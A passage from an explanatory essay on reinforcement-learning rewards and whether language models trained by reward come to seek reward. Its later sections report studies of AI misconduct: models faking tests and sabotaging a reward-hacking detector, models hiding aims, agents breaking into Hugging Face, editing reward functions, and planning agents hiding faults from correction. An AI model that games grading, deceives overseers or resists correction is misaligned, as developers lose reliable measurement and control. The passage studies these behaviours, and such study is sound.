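The fifth condition rules out this reversal. Under it, a step taken on Monday can shrink the difference between two Saturdays but cannot change which of them is better. The preference is reasonable, so it is better to defend the condition by adding "has promised" to the state than by calling the preference irrational.

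A reward machine does this systematically. It is a small set of memory states, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur and for issuing a reward at each move. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) credits the idea to Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues, who published it in 2018. *FORM* (2025) describes the machine's current state as an external memory. In the example, the machine moves from "no promise" to "promise" on Monday. On Saturday, if it is in the "promise" state, it issues 1 for helping and −1 for recharging; otherwise it issues the opposite. Then it returns to "no promise".

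Learning gets harder as the number of things to remember grows. Ten separate promises, each either remembered or not yet made, have 1,024 combinations, and the learner may need experience with many of them. The designer also has to decide in advance which events matter. If only the designer remembers the promise, the robot will receive a reward for helping on some Saturdays and a penalty on others without any visible reason, so a history-based reward can express a goal that the agent has no way to learn.

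### Rewards as one language for goals

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan conclude from these results that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to meet the five conditions, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They want researchers to consider other ways to state goals as well, including limits, logical formulas and open-ended goals, but they do not recommend abandoning rewards. They concede that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, because it has led to much of the field's success.

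They were more critical of two other assumptions. One is the field's focus on environments. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent, only examples such as Q-learning. The other is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. They would rather study agents that keep adapting.

Both complaints recall the Amherst project, which began with the adaptive unit rather than the task, and whose researchers were interested in searches without a natural end. Sutton and Barto also write in their textbook that an agent always tries to increase its reward and may never reach the maximum. Addressing the complaints would therefore partly return the field to concerns it started with, although a standard model of an agent would be new.

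The argument about rewards is a convincing warning, but it does not show that another language would be better for any particular job. A list of preferences can be as hard to write as a reward, and a logical formula still needs some way to handle uncertainty. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that a language should be judged on more than what it can express. Rewards became popular largely because they are easy to compute with.

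Bellman's one-step comparison works only because the value of the future does not depend on how the agent reached its present state. A Markov reward also ignores that history, so it cannot express the robot's promise. Adding the promise to the state keeps Bellman's method but increases the number of states to calculate. Replacing the reward with an ordered list of aims or a limit on risk requires different algorithms. Skalse and Abate note that researchers have developed some for tasks with several objectives, for risk and for certain modal tasks, so a machine may be able to learn a goal that no single Markov reward expresses.

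## Language models trained by reward: does reward become the goal?

Even if a designer finds a reward that expresses a goal exactly, they can't be sure that a system trained on it will pursue that goal. This has become a practical problem because companies now train language models with reward. Language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They first learn to predict the next token in a vast amount of existing text. At this stage they learn from corrections, because the text contains the right answer, and training with reward comes afterwards.

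### Where the reward comes from

One common reward is a learned score of human preference. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual version, a response that scores 1 point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time. The reward model can then grade responses that nobody has read. It also reproduces the raters' biases. If they tended to prefer long answers, the reward model will overrate padding, and the language model can learn to pad its responses.

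The other common reward comes from an automatic check. A program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Like Barto's film critic, the check can score a result without being able to produce a better one. But code that just contains a list of the outputs the tests expect will also pass.

In both cases, the whole response usually receives a single score. Whoever chose the raters or wrote the tests sets the standard for that score.

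### From a grade to a probability

The basic rule for learning from this number is

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's response, and π(y | x) is the probability of that response given the prompt. θ represents the network's weights, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the reward, α sets the speed of learning, and b is a baseline, often the average reward for that prompt. Current methods add refinements, such as a limit on how much one update can change the model.

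Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. The check gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so b is 0.2. For simplicity, let each answer have one weight of its own and let α be 1. If the model gives the right answer, R − b is 0.8, and the probability of that answer rises from 20% to about 47%. If it gives the wrong answer, R − b is −0.2, and the probability of the right answer rises only to about 21%, because the model usually fails.

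This is close to the law of effect, with two differences. The effect of a result depends on how it compares with the average, as in Michie's later noughts-and-crosses program. And because all prompts share the same weights, strengthening a response to one prompt can change the responses to many others.

The rule also assigns credit crudely. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a 1,000-token solution gets the same factor, R − b. If the answer is right, training makes any mistaken steps more likely along with the good ones.

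R appears in the formula only as a multiplier on the change in the weights. Like the payoff in the Amherst network, it isn't an input to the model, so a model can go through its whole training without ever observing its reward. The model may still come to pursue reward, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

### The case that a capable agent will seek its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must learn its goal from the rewards it receives while planning in an unfamiliar world. In the main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number in front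 of the camera. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its world.
2. It plans rationally, and this includes running experiments when the answer is worth having.
3. Nothing in its design strongly favours the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
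4. The experiment costs it little.
5. With enough options open to it, the agent can find a way to control its reward, and can beat people who try to stop it.

Once the piece of paper has worked, the agent's best plan is to keep it there and make sure nobody ever takes it away. More energy and more security always reduce the risk of interruption a little further, which is why Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

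Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this problem, but they have concerns about all of them. The proposals include agents that plan only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, and quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the better actions a person might take.

The best reply is that many learners don't fit the description. The argument is strong for a program that predicts its future reward and chooses the plan with the highest prediction, but the update rule above doesn't produce such a program by itself. It makes some responses more likely, and the resulting network may contain no hypothesis about reward. The more future systems are planners, the weaker this reply becomes. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the essayist Gwern considers reward to be the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

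### The case that reward only shapes dispositions

Also in 2022, the researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, seek reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to do so. Early in training, that processing concerns rubbish and bins, because the robot knows nothing about the button. By the time it understands what the button does, it is already disposed to tidy rooms. It can also predict that if it pressed the button, it would become a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying. So it leaves the button alone, much as people avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted.

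Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce reward seekers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward. If the corridor robot's door is red, a robot that heads for red doors does as well as one that seeks reward, so training does not favor the second. He adds that evolution selected for descendants without making descendants the main thing people care about.

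Turner's argument is weakest where it relies on the order of events. A language model trains on a lot of text about rewards, grades and cheating AI systems before it receives any reward. Reasoning about reward can therefore occur from the start of reward training, which can then strengthen it. Turner later accepted this and now thinks reward seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

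Training on varied tasks may also make reward more likely to become the goal. If a model both writes sonnets and fixes code, a habit that helps with sonnets is strengthened only occasionally, while considering how the work will be graded can help on every task. Grading errors also favor attention to the grading. When a model can't solve a problem but can fool its tests, it gets a reward of 1 for trying to satisfy the tests and 0 for trying to solve the problem.

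The two sides use the word "goal" differently. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which guides how feedback changes an agent, from a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. Reward is plainly a success metric for language models, but the two sides dispute whether it also becomes a target state. Once training ends, only the pursuit of target states remains, whereas people and other continual learners keep learning from feedback while they pursue target states.

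### What cheating shows

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Hacking can have quite different causes, and two situations help to tell them apart:

| What the model pursues | It could pass the tests with a fake solution | It could overwrite its recorded reward and leave the task undone |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | Solves it honestly | Does the task |
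| Passing the tests | Fakes it | Does what passes the tests |
| Reward | Fakes it | Overwrites the record |

Most of the evidence concerns the middle column, where the last two rows look the same. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR thought this might be because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. The cheating counts against the idea that o3 was simply trying to solve the problem, but a model that aims to pass tests would behave the same way as one that aims at reward.

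In a study published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked at what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways of fooling programming tests, such as ending the program early with the code that signals success. They then trained the model by reward on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

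At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on separate tests of its behaviour. The researchers had not rewarded it for sabotage or deceptive reasoning, but when they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

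The model may have come to value reward and acted to protect its access to it, which would explain quite well why it sabotaged a cheating detector. Alternatively, it may have learned something about its own character. In the text it was first trained on, people who cheat also tend to lie and sabotage, so a model that has learned to cheat may take on that character and do the same.

A further experiment favours the second reading. The researchers changed the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards were the same, so reward-seeking alone doesn't easily explain the drop. The experiment doesn't show why the model cheated on the tests in the first place. The study also doesn't show how often this would happen without intervention, because the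 researchers supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a milder result. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking gave 0% misaligned responses on the main measure, the same as a comparison model that hadn't learned to hack. But a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger in the hacking version. A version of o3-mini that hacked also sabotaged oversight more often than its comparison model. The stronger internal pattern fits the idea of a learned character. The 0% suggests that learning to cheat doesn't always lead to broader misalignment, though the two laboratories' methods differ too much to say why their results differ.

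Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues came closer to testing for an interest in grades, also in 2025. They collected more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to suit the quirks of a grading method, and trained GPT-4.1 and other models to imitate them. The models then cheated on new tasks. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when offered a choice, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they tended to write one that gave the maximum reward. The models had learned this apparent reward seeking by imitation, without being rewarded for cheating. A model can evidently learn such behaviour from examples, so finding it in a reward-trained model doesn't prove that the reward produced it.

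METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It concluded that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent might want to know this to do the task properly, to pass, or to get reward. METR had already called for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arise from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

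There is much less evidence for the last column of the table. In 2024 Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious cheats and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model did this in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view. The result does suggest that this model had no strong drive to increase its reward, though it may instead have failed to notice the opportunity or learned that people disapprove of such edits.

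Turner has also described a result that would prove him wrong. After ordinary training, with no instruction to maximize reward, a system would have to choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward in more than 70% of trials, across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. None of these studies reports such a result. A model's stated reasons won't settle the question either, because "To get a higher reward, I should do X" may be a statement of its aim, a loose way of talking about doing well, or a phrase it learned from texts about AI.

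### Sutton's view that language models have no goal

Richard Sutton doubts that language models have goals. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a situation but has no standard for judging whether saying it was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning does have such a standard, since the right thing to do is whatever brings reward.

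Patel replied that models trained by reward had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof and is in some way given that goal. But he regards mathematics as a matter of computation, whereas an agent has to learn from experience how the physical world responds to its actions.

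This concession matters more than Sutton allowed. His objection is a good one against a model that has only learned to predict text, but during training by reward, a model's response affects what follows, and the reward supplies the standard he says is missing. This works for code as well as mathematics, because a program can test whether the code runs.

Sutton also objects that a language model in use doesn't learn from what happens. If a user's reply is unexpected, the model's weights don't change. Patel pointed out that a model can change its approach within a single conversation, for instance by abandoning a line of proof, but Sutton meant lasting change. In a later conversation that Sequoia Capital published as *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the phrase "continual learning" redundant because all learning is continual.

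But a system that has stopped learning can still pursue a goal. A chess program plays to win after its designers freeze its weights. It just can't adjust when its learned behavior no longer suits its environment, like the simulated creature at Amherst that kept returning to where the tree had been. So language models' inability to keep learning is a reason to call them limited, but only a weak reason to say they have no goals.

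### Rewards drawn from the world

Agents that learn throughout their lives need rewards wherever they go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards based on a person's judgement of an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert who grades a cake recipe by reading it can only reward recipes that look good to experts. A learner trained this way can't discover a method that its judges would undervalue. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure an action's consequences, such as a report of how the cake tasted from someone who baked it.

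Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. For everyday goals, they propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number as the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wanted to learn Spanish, it might be based on exam results. The user would also occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it calculates the reward. Learning would therefore happen at two levels, with the agent learning to maximize the measured reward and the network learning to adjust that reward to increase the user's satisfaction.

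Silver and Sutton think this would help with safety. If an agent began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and say the same is true when people set goals for one another.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal leaves unsolved the hard problem of what the reward should be. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user. Byrnes thinks adjusting the mix of measures doesn't help, even with 100 to choose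 from, if every available mix has some dangerous way to score well.

Designers currently correct such faults as they appear, and Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, because such an agent could hide the fault until nobody could fix it. His conclusion depends on that forecast. Present models sometimes conceal cheating, but designers can still retrain them.

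Turner's argument doesn't reassure Byrnes, even though an agent that doesn't seek reward has no use for a paint shaker. He accepts that a learned sense of what is good can differ from the reward, and gives the example of a person who avoids addictive drugs. From a designer's point of view, that person has rejected the reward and kept aims of their own, which would be kind only by luck.

Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the difficulty will grow in future systems because designers write reward functions in code rather than in ordinary language. A designer could put a language model inside the reward function to judge whether the user really got fitter. That would catch the paint shaker if the model had enough information. Byrnes answers that the agent would still cheat, but in a different way, because it would gain by finding the judge's mistakes.
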